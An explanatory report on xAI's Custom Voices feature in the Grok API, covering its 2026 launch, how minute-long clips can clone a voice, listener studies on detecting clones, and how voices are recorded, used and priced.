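# xAI's Custom Voices: voice cloning in the Grok API

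## What did xAI launch in May 2026?

Custom Voices is a voice-cloning feature of the Grok API, the service through which the American company xAI lets outside developers use its Grok AI models. A user records about a minute of speech, and xAI's software produces a synthetic copy of the voice, which xAI calls a custom voice. The copy can read out any text the user supplies or speak for an automated agent that talks with callers on the telephone.

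xAI released Custom Voices on 1 May 2026, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, the company's log of API changes. Some press coverage gives 2 May. xAI's own dates for an earlier voice product also differ by a day, with 16 December 2025 in the log and 17 December on the announcement.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On 4 October, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, following President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company has since put the newest name on many older pages, including those about the May launch.

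xAI set out the offer in its launch announcement, SpaceXSI's *Custom Voices*. The user records about a minute of natural speech on xAI's website. The software checks that the speaker owns the voice, processes the recording and delivers a finished voice, and xAI puts the time for all of this at under two minutes. Speech in a custom voice then costs the same as speech in one of xAI's ready-made voices. The news site The Decoder, in *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech*, gave the same figures at the time, and it attributed the two-minute claim to xAI and not to any trial of its own.

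xAI has given different figures for how much speech a clone needs. The announcement opens with "a few seconds of audio" but later mentions about a minute, while a later product page, xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, gives two minutes. The developer documentation, xAI's *Custom Voices*, partly reconciles these figures. The system accepts a clip of any length up to 120 seconds, but xAI warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail and recommends 90 seconds or more.

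Alongside cloning, xAI opened a Voice Library, a page that lists its ready-made voices together with the customer's own. The Decoder counted more than 80 ready-made voices in 28 languages at launch. By October 2026, SpaceXSI's *Voice Overview* listed a full set of 28 named voices, each able to speak every language the service supports. The launch announcement no longer mentions the library.

The product is mainly for developers and businesses, though anyone with an account can record a voice without writing code. Custom voices belong to a "team", xAI's word for a customer account with one or more members, and other customers cannot use them. Companies with an Enterprise contract can also submit an audio file instead of recording live. xAI offers the feature only in the United States, except Illinois.

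### The parts of a voice service

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of addresses to which one program can send requests and from which it gets replies. To create a spoken greeting, a developer sends the text and a voice's identifier to xAI's speech address and gets back an audio file. The console is the website where customers record voices to clone and get the keys that their programs use to identify themselves. Each finished clone has a short identifier, which the developer uses in place of a ready-made voice's name without changing anything else in the program.

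Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. xAI's version accepts tags within the text for a laugh, a sigh, a pause or a whisper, and the tags work with custom voices as they do with ready-made ones. A custom voice can also speak other languages, so a person who recorded only English can be heard in Spanish or Japanese.

Speech-to-text software turns spoken audio into written text. Developers use it to transcribe meetings and phone calls. In Custom Voices, xAI also uses it to confirm that a user has read a set phrase aloud.

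A live voice agent listens to a caller, works out a reply and speaks it. During the conversation, it can also use other software, for example to search the web or change an order. One way to build such an agent is to chain three programs together: speech-to-text, a language model that writes the reply, and text-to-speech. xAI instead uses one model that takes in speech and produces speech. LiveKit, whose software carries live audio for xAI's agents, explains the benefits in *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI*. A single model can register how something was said as well as the words, laugh or whisper in return, and reply faster, in under 700 milliseconds. Speed matters because a pause of several seconds on the phone sounds like a dropped line.

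A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a stretch of speech. Engineers train the program so that clips of the same person produce similar lists, whatever the person is saying, and clips of different people produce less similar ones. Software can then compare the voices in two recordings by measuring the distance between their lists. Before xAI creates a custom voice, it compares an embedding of the set phrase with one of the longer recording to confirm that the same person made both.

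### The products before and after

Custom Voices was the fifth in a run of voice releases that had begun less than five months earlier.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | Voice Agent API, later renamed the Speech to Speech API |
| 16 March 2026 | Text-to-speech |
| 15 April 2026 | Speech-to-text |
| 23 April 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, later renamed Grok Voice 1.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | Custom Voices |
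| July 2026 | 21 new flagship voices |
| 29 July 2026 | Grok Voice 2.0 |
| 14 October 2026 | Grok Voice 3.0 |

The Voice Agent API gave developers the technology that already ran Grok's spoken mode in xAI's phone apps and in Tesla cars. *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), xAI's announcement, named three of the voices, Ara, Eve and Leo, and promised separate text-to-speech and speech-to-text services "in the next few weeks". Text-to-speech took three months and speech-to-text took four. *Grok Speech to Text and Text to Speech APIs* (2026) presented both on 17 April and gave results from xAI's own transcription tests. Grok's overall word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, was 6.9%, against 9.0% for ElevenLabs, a rival speech company. That accuracy is probably ample for Custom Voices, which uses speech-to-text to recognise a set phrase that a user reads into a microphone,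 an easier task than transcribing phone calls and meetings.

A week later, xAI launched Think Fast 1.0, the model that would speak in many of the cloned voices. xAI had developed it with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and by the launch it was answering Starlink's sales and support line. *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) reports that one in five callers with a sales inquiry bought the service while on the phone with the agent, and that the agent resolved 70% of support inquiries with no human involved. It could also issue replacement hardware and grant credits on its own. These results are striking if they hold up, but they are a seller's numbers about a sister company, and xAI did not say how human staff had done on the same line. When Custom Voices arrived eight days later, customers could give a cloned voice to an agent that sells and negotiates in real time, as well as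 to a program that reads scripts.

Cloning changed whose voice the existing services could use, without adding a new kind of service. Text-to-speech and the live agent could speak in the copied voice, and speech-to-text checked the set phrase.

Grok 4.3, a new version of xAI's general-purpose language model, reached the API at about the same time as Custom Voices. A 12 May round-up by the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) called the Grok 4.3 launch "oddly quiet". xAI announced Custom Voices and listed it in its release notes, which have no entry for Grok 4.3.

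In July, SpaceXSI's *21 New Flagship Grok Voices* introduced ready-made voices for particular jobs, such as support, advertising or education. xAI also retrained the original five voices (Ara, Eve, Leo, Rex and Sal) to improve their pacing and emphasis. The announcement also mentioned that customers could clone their own voice instead, but for many purposes a ready-made one will do.

Grok Voice 2.0 followed at the end of the month. Its name has caused some confusion because Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), an independent log of changes to xAI's documentation, listed it on 29 July as "grok-voice-think-fast-2.0". xAI now uses the shorter form for both generations. The new model began to speak after 0.70 seconds on average, down from 1.25 for its predecessor. It also scored 95.1%, up from 77.8%, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how naturally an agent handles pauses, turn-taking and interruptions.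 This is the larger change for callers, because clumsy timing is one sign that they are talking to a machine. Both results come from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, as quoted in xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*.

Version 3.0, current since October, took first place on the same firm's overall index of speech-to-speech models. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) gives its score as 86.9, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 83.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 82.6. Duncan Riley's report (2026) for the technology news site SiliconANGLE put the lead over both rivals in its headline. According to the company, Grok Voice now handles millions of conversations a day across Tesla and SpaceX. Developers who had chosen "the latest" model in their settings moved to 3.0 automatically, and the API stayed the same, so an agent with a custom voice could gain a more capable model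 without any work by its owner.

None of these scores measures how closely a cloned voice resembles the original. The index combines reasoning about spoken questions, success at customer-service tasks and the preferences of people who compared agents in blind calls. xAI's launch announcement includes a recording of Tyler, a host of SpaceX's broadcasts, next to one of his clone, so that listeners can judge the likeness themselves. But xAI chose the samples, and a professional presenter is a favourable subject.

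### What xAI proposes the voices for

The announcement lists six uses, most of them commercial. A business can give its customer-support agent its own brand voice instead of a preset that competitors could also use. Video makers and podcasters can narrate at length without re-recording every line, and authors can turn a manuscript into an audiobook chapter by chapter without a studio. Game developers can voice their characters without booking an actor for each new piece of dialogue. xAI also suggests that international companies deliver their chief executive's keynote in every major language, in the executive's own voice.

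In several of these cases, the voice belongs to someone other than the person or company that wants to use it. A brand needs an employee or a hired actor to supply one, and a game studio needs performers. xAI requires the speaker to take part. A communications department, for example, cannot clone the chief executive's voice from last year's speech, because the chief executive has to read the set phrase.

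The last use xAI proposes is accessibility. People who have lost the ability to speak could have a personal voice, so that their speech device sounds like them. This could benefit them more than any of the commercial uses would, but it fits worst with the rest of the announcement, where xAI states, "You can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording." Someone who can no longer speak cannot read a phrase aloud, and only old recordings of their voice remain. The console can therefore help someone who expects to lose their speech, for example after a diagnosis of motor neurone disease, if they make the recording in time. For someone who has already lost it, the only option in xAI's documentation is the Enterprise contract, which lets a customer submit an existing audio file. A hospital or a maker of speech devices would be more likely to hold such a contract than a patient.

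## How can a minute of speech be enough to copy a voice?

A minute of speech is enough because the recording only has to supply the sound of a particular voice. The cloning software can already generate speech, because its makers trained it on recordings of a very large number of people. That training covered nearly everything else speech requires, such as turning letters into sounds, running the sounds together and raising the pitch for a question.

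Voice-cloning models are trained on many thousands of hours of speech. Zyphra, a San Francisco company, trained its model ZONOS3-Mini on 6.1 million hours of recordings, or almost 700 years of sound (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*). *PilotTTS* (2026) describes a system trained on far less, about 200,000 hours. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, trained a smaller Turkish model on 18,195 hours, most of it generated by a larger model.

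Training can also fail to teach a model to talk. After 54,000 training steps, a larger version of Saygili and colleagues' model still got at least 84% of characters wrong because it had not learned to match text with sound. A minute of one person's speech, perhaps 150 words, could not teach a model to do that from scratch.

### From 1.44 million numbers to a few hundred

Digital audio is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the strength of the sound wave at one instant. xAI recommends recording at 24,000 samples a second, so a minute of speech contains 1.44 million numbers. Most of that detail concerns the particular words the person said, and the copy will say different ones. ZONOS3-Mini can reduce the clip to a speaker embedding of 192 numbers, 1/7,500 as many as in the recording.

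Even if each of the 192 numbers could take only two values, high or low, they would allow 2^192 combinations, about 6 × 10^57. The numbers are useful only because the model has learned what kind of speech goes with them. Clark and colleagues could make a voice sound older or younger, or more male or female, by shifting its numbers in a chosen direction.

Researchers also use these lists to grade clones. They compare an embedding of the clone's speech with one of a real recording using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score is 1 if the directions match and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. Two real clips of the same person score well below 1. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), such pairs averaged 0.66, and pairs from different people averaged 0.09. Scores from different embedding programs cannot be compared directly because each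 program has its own scale.

A clone is partly a guess, because a minute of ordinary talk is unlikely to include the speaker's shout, whisper or pronunciation of every name. The model fills the gaps with what it has learned from other people's speech. It has to guess most when the clone speaks a language that isn't in the clip, as it might when used for xAI's suggestion of giving a chief executive's keynote in every major language. Some systems handle a change of language better than others. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), it lowered similarity by only about 0.05. When Saygili and colleagues cloned English speakers' voices in Turkish, an early version of their small model scored 0.41, against 0.64 for a model more than four times its size.

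### Retraining a model on one speaker

One way to copy a voice is to take a model that can already generate speech and train it further on the person's recordings and their transcripts. This training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces those recordings more closely. This produces a version of the model that specialises in one speaker.

Storing a full copy of the model for every customer would be wasteful, so engineers often train a small add-on instead, usually with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves each original grid of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner grids. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has about 1.05 million weights. At rank 32, the setting in *Alania-2*, the thin grids measure 1,024 by 32 and 32 by 1,024 and have 65,536 weights in total, a sixteenth as many.

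PatientDesk AI, the company behind the Turkish model, sells clones of this kind. A customer supplies one to five minutes of speech. Software cuts it into utterances of 3 to 15 seconds, drops the noisy ones, transcribes the rest and sets a tenth aside for testing. It then trains the add-on for 200 to 400 steps, which takes 84 to 126 seconds on a single data-centre chip. The whole job takes 3 to 4.5 minutes. The company uses the add-on only if it does better on the test speech than a clone made without retraining.

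Retrained clones usually sound closer to the speaker than instant ones. Across four speakers, Saygili and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.770 for retrained clones and 0.651 for instant ones. The sample was small, but the gain appeared in every run. The retrained voices were slightly less intelligible, with 2.6% of characters wrong against 1.9%. More speech did not always help. An add-on trained on 580 seconds of one person scored 0.68, while one trained on 78 seconds of the same person scored 0.72. The researchers suspect that matching the recording session mattered more than the amount of audio.

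### Giving a fixed model a voice to follow

The alternative, called conditioning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies a sample of the voice as an input alongside the text. The model learns to use this sample during training, where each example contains two stretches of speech by the same person. It receives the first as audio and the second only as text, and has to produce the audio for the second. Repeating the first stretch doesn't help because the words differ, but the speaker's voice is the same in both, so the model learns to take the voice from the audio and the words from the text. Eventually it can do this for people who were not in its training data. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning, which *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines as cloning from a single sample of the speaker's voice.

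A model can take in the voice as a speaker embedding or as audio tokens made from the clip itself. A codec, which is a program that compresses sound, makes these tokens by replacing each short slice of audio with entries from a fixed catalogue. The model can then predict speech token by token, much as a language model predicts text. Microsoft's VALL-E made this approach prominent in 2023.

Early systems of this type gave the model the clip and its transcript, followed by the new text, and the model continued the recording in the same voice. Saygili and colleagues first produced their instant clones this way, using a model that works with compressed sound but without a fixed catalogue. Users complained of skipped words, silent gaps and loops, and with clips of 20 seconds or more, the model left out about half of every text. The team then supplied the clip only as a guide to the voice, without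 a transcript, and added automatic checks on the output. Skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% over 200 test runs, and on clean recordings the likeness did not change.

### One system from clip to sound

ZONOS3-Mini is a good system to examine in detail because Zyphra has released its weights and code. When guided by an embedding, it works as follows.

1. A separate program, the speaker encoder, turns the clip into 192 numbers. A further layer expands these to the 1,024 numbers that the main model uses for each position in its input, so the whole voice occupies a single position.
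2. Another program cuts the text into pieces from a list of 8,192 common words and word fragments.
3. The main model reads the voice and the text and predicts the speech one frame at a time, at 15 frames a second. Each frame consists of ten codes, and each code is a choice among 4,096 entries. One code mainly carries the content of the speech, and the other nine add acoustic detail.
4. For every frame, the model can make its prediction twice, once with the voice and once without. The software combines them as *without* + 1.5 × (*with* − *without*), which exaggerates whatever is particular to this speaker.
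5. A decoder turns the codes into a sound wave of 44,100 samples a second. On a data-centre chip, the first sound comes out after 85 milliseconds. Compressed versions also run in real time on a laptop or a phone.

When audio tokens are the guide, the codec converts the clip into the same kind of codes, which go in front of the text. A minute takes up 60 × 15 × 10 = 9,000 codes. That is far more than the embedding's 192 numbers, but only one code for every 160 audio samples at xAI's recommended sample rate. Training used guide clips of 1 to 60 seconds.

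Clark and colleagues tested both methods in dozens of languages, on clean readings and rougher everyday recordings. They scored similarity from 0 to 100.

| Speech compared with the guide clip | Clean readings | Everyday recordings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone from an embedding | 83.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Clone from audio tokens | 76.5 | 58.1 | 69.8 |
| Another real recording of the person | 70.7 | 79.3 | 73.8 |

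On clean readings, both kinds of clone scored higher for similarity than the person did. A person's voice, microphone and room vary between recordings, while a clone has only one clip to imitate, so the higher score doesn't mean the clone is more authentic. Zyphra's last stage of training also rewarded the model for similarity, measured by the same program later used to grade it. But the reward gave similarity little weight, and the overall score rose by only 1.4 points in post-training, so the reward explains at most a small part of the result.

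The embedding's lead is largest on everyday recordings. Audio tokens carry the room, the microphone and the speaker's rhythm along with the voice, and all of these can cause the model to make mistakes. Clark and colleagues expect audio tokens to give strong results in a larger model, which could make better use of the extra detail. The codec also limits how closely the output can match the original voice. When the researchers compressed and decompressed real speech without any cloning, its similarity to the original was 88.7.

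### How much speech a clone needs

For likeness alone, a few seconds of speech can be enough. In the text-to-audio-video study, similarity dropped sharply for clips under two seconds, rose up to about four seconds and then levelled off. Human ratings in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) followed a similar curve, from 3.87 for two-second clips to 4.02 for six seconds and 4.03 for eight. The Turkish model's similarity rose from 0.56 with five-second clips to about 0.65 with clips of 20 to 30 seconds, but it got 47% of characters wrong with a one-minute clip and 90% with a two-minute clip.

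So the useful length depends on the system, and xAI's preference for 90 seconds or more suggests that its system can handle long clips. The documentation from SpaceXSI recommends longer clips because they contain more variety in the speaker's rhythm and intonation. That reason is plausible, and similarity scores could easily miss the benefit, because engineers design speaker embeddings to stay the same however a person is talking. Four seconds may be enough to identify a voice but not to show how the speaker tells a story or calms an angry customer.

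### What xAI's documentation suggests about its method

xAI has published no account of how Custom Voices makes its copies. The launch announcement from SpaceXSI promises a "production-ready voice model", which could mean a model retrained for the customer or simply a stored voice that a shared model follows. What can be said about the method is therefore inference from how the product behaves.

Several details suggest that xAI uses conditioning rather than retraining. It accepts clips of any length up to its maximum, and three or four seconds of speech would be very little to retrain on. In the documentation's sample program, one command uploads the clip and the next generates speech in the new voice, without a step to wait for training. The service's reply to the upload has no field for training progress. Custom voices also work in both text-to-speech and the single-model live agent. A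 LoRA add-on fits only the model it was trained for, so with retraining xAI would probably need a separate add-on for each service and new ones whenever it replaced a model. It could train them from the original clip, which it keeps, but supplying that clip to each model would be simpler.

If xAI does use conditioning, the guide probably contains more than the speaker's identity. SpaceXSI warns that the copy will pick up the recording's delivery, echo and background noise, the thump of a badly recorded "p", and flaws from file compression. Clark and colleagues describe audio tokens as carrying the same kinds of information. An embedding trained only to tell speakers apart should discard much of this information, though never all. Retraining would copy these flaws too, so the warning helps distinguish between the two forms of conditioning but does not rule out retraining.

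The promised speed also doesn't settle which method xAI uses. If xAI's two minutes include recording a minute of speech, less than a minute remains for the checks and processing, which is shorter than any of PatientDesk's training runs. If the two minutes start after the recording, a quick retraining would fit, especially on faster hardware. xAI could also combine the methods, for example by conditioning on short clips and retraining on long ones. It most likely conditions on the clip's own audio, but only xAI can confirm this.

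### How close clones come to real voices

Listening studies test either whether a clone sounds like a particular person or whether it sounds like a person at all. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both. They cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, using each speaker's responses to just two prompts. In the identity test, 304 listeners who hadn't been told that some voices were artificial heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, for 83% of pairs that matched a person with their clone, and for 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

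In a later study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners judged recordings of 100 public figures and clones of their voices made by Cartesia, another speech company. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording as the same person 59% of the time, compared with 83% in the earlier study. Real speech was also harder to match in the newer study. Listeners heard two real recordings of one person as the same speaker only 69% of the time, and recordings of two different people as the same speaker 26% of the time. The public figures' recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, while each speaker in the earlier study recorded every clip through the same web application, which probably made real pairs easier to match. The clones fell short of real speech by 10 percentage points in the newer study and about 17 in the older one, but the studies also used different tools and speakers,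 so the smaller gap does not show that cloning improved in between.

A clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies, so realism is a separate question from likeness. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, a second group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and labelled it real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used a similar task with 40 real voices and their ElevenLabs clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. Two groups of 50 British listeners judged the voices, and the second group also heard AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. The largest of these studies is *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, for which Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments through an online game. Many of the 138 systems they tested were not cloning a named person, so their results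 are evidence about realism, not likeness.

| Study | Listeners | Real speech judged real | Artificial speech judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second group | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 1,768 in all | 64% | 39% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

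In the Lavan experiments, listeners could barely tell clones from people, if at all. In the others, they were right more than half the time but made many mistakes. Part of the gap probably comes from how the clips were prepared. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, regenerated clips with obvious faults, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and artificial voices. This removed some of the cues that a voice is human. Barrington and colleagues found that spontaneous speech was easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. A cloned voice should therefore pass as human more easily when reading out a delivery notice than in a conversation.

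How listeners judge a voice also depends on the other voices they hear. When Lavan and colleagues mixed human recordings with the invented AI voices, listeners judged the recordings to be human 81% of the time, but this fell to 62% when the same recordings were mixed with clones. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021 and found mainly that listeners were about as good at spotting fakes as before, but that their accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. The researchers attribute this drop to growing distrust of recordings in general, but the newer game also contained better fakes, which may have made players doubt the real clips they heard alongside them.

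Practice helps people recognize fake voices only a little, at best. Players in that game were told the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

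Some people get worse copies than others. Listeners in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) rated clones of Mandarin speakers with regional accents as less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes an experiment with about a minute of speech per person, the amount xAI asks for. A commercial system copied six healthy voices well but was less faithful to those of six speakers with dysphonia, a disorder that can make the voice hoarse or strained. With only 12 speakers, this is early evidence, but it is directly relevant to the accessibility use xAI proposes. Someone whose illness has already affected their voice might get back a smoother voice than their own, which only some people would welcome.

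Listeners can also prefer a clone that sounds less like the speaker. In *HeyGen Voice* (2026), HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video presenters, had listeners compare its voice clones with those of its competitors. Against ElevenLabs, HeyGen's clones won 61.5% of votes for better narrator but 43.1% for resemblance to the speaker. Against Cartesia, they won 77.9% and 22.7%. HeyGen was testing its own product, but it had no reason to exaggerate its poor scores for resemblance.

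### What tests of xAI's voices have covered

None of these studies included xAI's clones, and no independent controlled test of them appears to exist. Zyphra's comparison with commercial cloning services covers Cartesia, Inworld and ElevenLabs but not xAI. Apart from the sample that xAI chose for its launch, MindStudio, a software company, has published an informal account of a demonstration that compared a Grok clone with the real voice. It reports that the clone had none of the usual signs of artificial speech and sounded so clean that it seemed like the more professional recording. This favorable account is one writer's impression, and the clone may have sounded cleaner because it failed to reproduce some of the original voice's roughness.

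There is better evidence on xAI's ready-made voices. *GEPARD* (2026) tested Grok's text-to-speech on 1,088 prompts without cloning. A speech recogniser got 1.5% of the words wrong, about the same as for the other commercial systems. A program that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality gave Grok 5.10, the highest score of the 12 systems compared. Human ratings of this kind normally stop at 5, so the score is more useful for ranking the systems than for predicting listeners' ratings.

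Techstackups' *Grok TTS* tested the ready-made voices on five difficult passages, including one full of numbers and unusual names, and judged xAI's text-to-speech the best on the market. A live agent that the reviewer set up to book dental appointments still sounded "pretty obviously artificial", which the review blames mostly on the agent's instructions. These results show that xAI's software speaks clearly and well in voices the company selected and prepared. The reviewer could not try cloning from outside the United States, so the review does not show how closely the software can follow a customer's voice.

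## How is a custom voice made, used and paid for?

A customer makes a custom voice either by recording it on xAI's website or, with an Enterprise contract, by sending xAI an audio file. Either way, the customer gets a voice ID, a code of eight lowercase letters and digits such as "nlbqfwie", which their programs use to call up the voice. Creating the voice is free, and xAI charges only for the speech generated with it.

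### The console route

The user records in the console's Voice Library. SpaceXSI's launch announcement shows the first three steps, and the documentation adds the fourth.

1. The user reads the set phrase aloud, and the software checks the words.
2. The user talks naturally for about a minute. This longer recording is the reference clip.
3. xAI compares the voices in the two recordings, then processes the clip.
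4. The finished voice appears as a card in the Voice Library. A menu on the card has an option to copy the voice ID.

Someone who only wants an audio file may not need to write a program. On the console's test page, Techstackups' reviewer typed in text, picked a ready-made voice and a language, and downloaded the result. A cloned voice should work there the same way.

Each team can have 30 custom voices, a limit that has not changed since launch. A team that reaches the limit has to delete a voice or ask xAI to raise it. The command that lists a team's voices can return up to 1,000 at a time, so xAI seems to have planned for much larger collections.

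### The Enterprise route

Customers with an Enterprise contract can skip the console and send the reference clip to xAI's API from a program. The API rejects these requests from teams without such a contract. Each request must contain an audio file and the customer's key, and everything else is optional. The documentation for this route doesn't include a step in which the speaker reads a phrase aloud.

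The optional details are a name, a description and labels for gender, age, accent, language, tone and intended use. They appear to work only as catalogue entries. A customer can change the tone label from "warm" to "calm" at any time. SpaceXSI states that such edits never alter the underlying audio, so the speaker has to make a calmer recording to get a calmer voice.

xAI recommends an uncompressed WAV file with a single channel. It also accepts compressed formats such as MP3, and even MP4 and MKV, which people mostly use for video. A sample rate above 24,000 a second brings no benefit because xAI reduces the recording to that rate anyway, while a lower one makes the copy less faithful. If the request succeeds, the reply contains the new voice ID, and the program can use it in its next request.

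This route suits a company that has many voices to load or has already recorded its performers in a studio. For a single voice, the console is simpler, and any customer can use it where xAI offers cloning.

### What to record, and for how long

xAI's different figures for clip length conflict less than they seem to. A few seconds is enough for the software to accept a clip, about a minute is what the announcement asks console users to record, and 90 seconds or more is xAI's advice for the best result. SpaceXSI already gave that advice in the launch version of the documentation. Speakers should stop before two minutes, because the API rejects a longer file instead of trimming it.

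Because the copy also takes on the speaker's delivery, SpaceXSI advises customers to record the kind of speech they want to generate:

- **Customer support:** the speaker acts out parts of real calls, including the greeting, putting the caller on hold, solving a problem and saying goodbye.
- **Audiobooks:** the speaker reads a few paragraphs of prose at the pace the finished book should have.
- **A conversational assistant:** the speaker explains something without a script, as if to a friend.
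- **News or documentary:** the speaker reads a short article in a broadcasting voice.

According to xAI, a recording that suits the intended use gives better results than a more polished one that doesn't. If the speaker sounds as if they are reading from a script, the clone will sound that way in every conversation. If a person's voice will be used both to narrate training videos and to answer the phone, two custom voices made from separate recordings would probably work best, although each would count towards the team's limit of 30.

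Faults in the recording also carry over to the cloned voice, so xAI suggests a small room with soft furnishings and a studio or good USB microphone. A pop filter, a screen in front of the microphone, softens the bursts of air from "p" and "b". The speaker should turn off fans, air conditioning and phone notifications, and nobody else should be audible. Phone earbuds are usable, but they add noticeable noise.

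It helps to get the recording right before using the voice in any program, because xAI offers no way to replace a voice's audio later. A customer who wants a better take has to delete the voice and create another. The new voice would presumably have a new ID, which the customer would have to enter in every program that used the old one.

### Putting the voice to work

The same voice ID works in three services. For one-off speech, a program sends the ID, the text and a language setting, and xAI returns a finished audio file. One request can contain up to 60,000 characters, enough for a little over an hour of speech. In May, the reseller OpenRouter's *xAI* listed a limit of 15,000. A book of 500,000 characters now takes nine requests, down from 34 under the lower limit.

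Streamed speech is for text that is still being written, for example by a chatbot. The program gives the voice ID when it opens a connection, then sends text and receives audio in pieces, so the listener can hear the beginning before the rest is written. There is no limit on the total length. If the listener interrupts, the program can cancel the rest of the sentence and start a new one on the same connection. Reusing the connection avoids a delay of about 0.6 seconds for users far from xAI's servers, according to the developer guide, SpaceXSI's *Text to Speech*.

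Live conversation runs through the Voice Agent API, renamed the Speech to Speech API on 23 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' log. At the start of a session, the program sends a settings message with the voice ID and written instructions for the agent. The agent listens and replies in the cloned voice. The API can also give the agent a phone number or connect it to one the customer already has, and it can transfer a call to another number. xAI's API reference, *Voice*, lists the commands.

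A voice ID works only for the team that owns the voice, and xAI's software returns "not found" if another team's program sends it. The customer's API key is more sensitive, because anyone who has it could make the cloned voice say anything at the customer's expense. xAI tells developers to keep the key on their own servers and never put it in a web page, where visitors could read it. For live conversations in a browser, xAI issues temporary keys.

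A custom voice inherits all the controls of xAI's text-to-speech, including the 26 speech tags xAI lists. Fourteen insert a pause or a sound, such as a sigh or a giggle, and the other 12 change how the voice delivers a passage, for example by making it softer, faster or sung. Techstackups' reviewer found it best to use tags sparingly with the ready-made voices, because they already took their tone from the text and extra tags often made them sound forced. If clones behave the same way, choosing a suitable recording will work better than relying on tags.

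The customer can also vary the speed from 0.7 to 1.5 times normal and supply up to 200 corrections for words the voice mispronounces, such as brand names. The guide lists 20 language settings, which cover 16 languages because three are regional varieties of Arabic, two of Spanish and two of Portuguese. Other languages may work less accurately. xAI has advertised "25+ languages".

### The Voice Library

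At launch, most of the 80-plus ready-made voices were tied to one language. Techstackups' reviewer counted 89 voices across 28 locales (regional versions of a language, such as Mexican or European Spanish). Only five of the voices were fully multilingual, so a business that wanted to greet English and Japanese callers in the same voice had to choose one of those five or clone a voice of its own. The reviewer also had trouble finding particular accents because the console had no filter for them.

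The 21 voices xAI added in July are all multilingual. SpaceXSI's October guide lists the current 28 voices, suggests uses for most of them, and labels four with an accent: two British, one Australian and one Indian. It omits the older single-language voices, which xAI may have withdrawn.

With the July voices, customers no longer need a custom voice to have a wide choice of multilingual speakers. A company still has a reason to clone if it wants a voice its competitors cannot use.

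### What the speech costs

xAI more than tripled its text-to-speech price within weeks of launching Custom Voices. The original price was $4.20 per million characters, and it survives in a copy of xAI's April announcement on the product-information site devicebase. On xAI's own website, the xAI announcement still has the date 17 April but now gives the price as $15. SpaceXSI's release notes have no entry for the increase.

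A tutorial from 3 May, Build Fast with AI's *xAI Voice Cloning API* (2026), still quoted $4.20. OpenRouter added xAI's text-to-speech on 15 May and lists it at $15, which suggests that the price rose in the first half of May, though OpenRouter could have changed its listing later. The price had certainly risen by mid-June, when xAI's *Grok Voice*, a product page with a price list, showed $15. xAI's current price page, *Text to Speech*, updated on 11 September, has the same figure.

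Live conversation cost $0.05 a minute at launch. AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, listed the same rate, plus $0.004 for each text message sent to the agent. Grok Voice 2.0, released on 29 July, cost $0.08 a minute. A week later, xAI switched everyone who had chosen "the latest" model to version 2.0 and told them they didn't need to do anything. Those customers presumably began paying 60% more per minute unless they had asked for the old model by name.

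The price stayed at $0.08 with version 3.0, as *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency* (Levytam, 2026) also reported. The API reference now lists only versions 2.0 and 3.0, so the $0.05 rate seems to be gone.

Techstackups worked out the cost of two typical jobs at the launch prices. The table adds the current ones.

| Job | Cost at launch prices | Cost at current prices |
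|---|---|---|
| A 200-page audiobook (500,000 characters) | 0.5 × $4.20 = $2.10 | 0.5 × $15 = $7.50 |
| 1,000 support calls of five minutes each | 5,000 × $0.05 = $250 | 5,000 × $0.08 = $400 |

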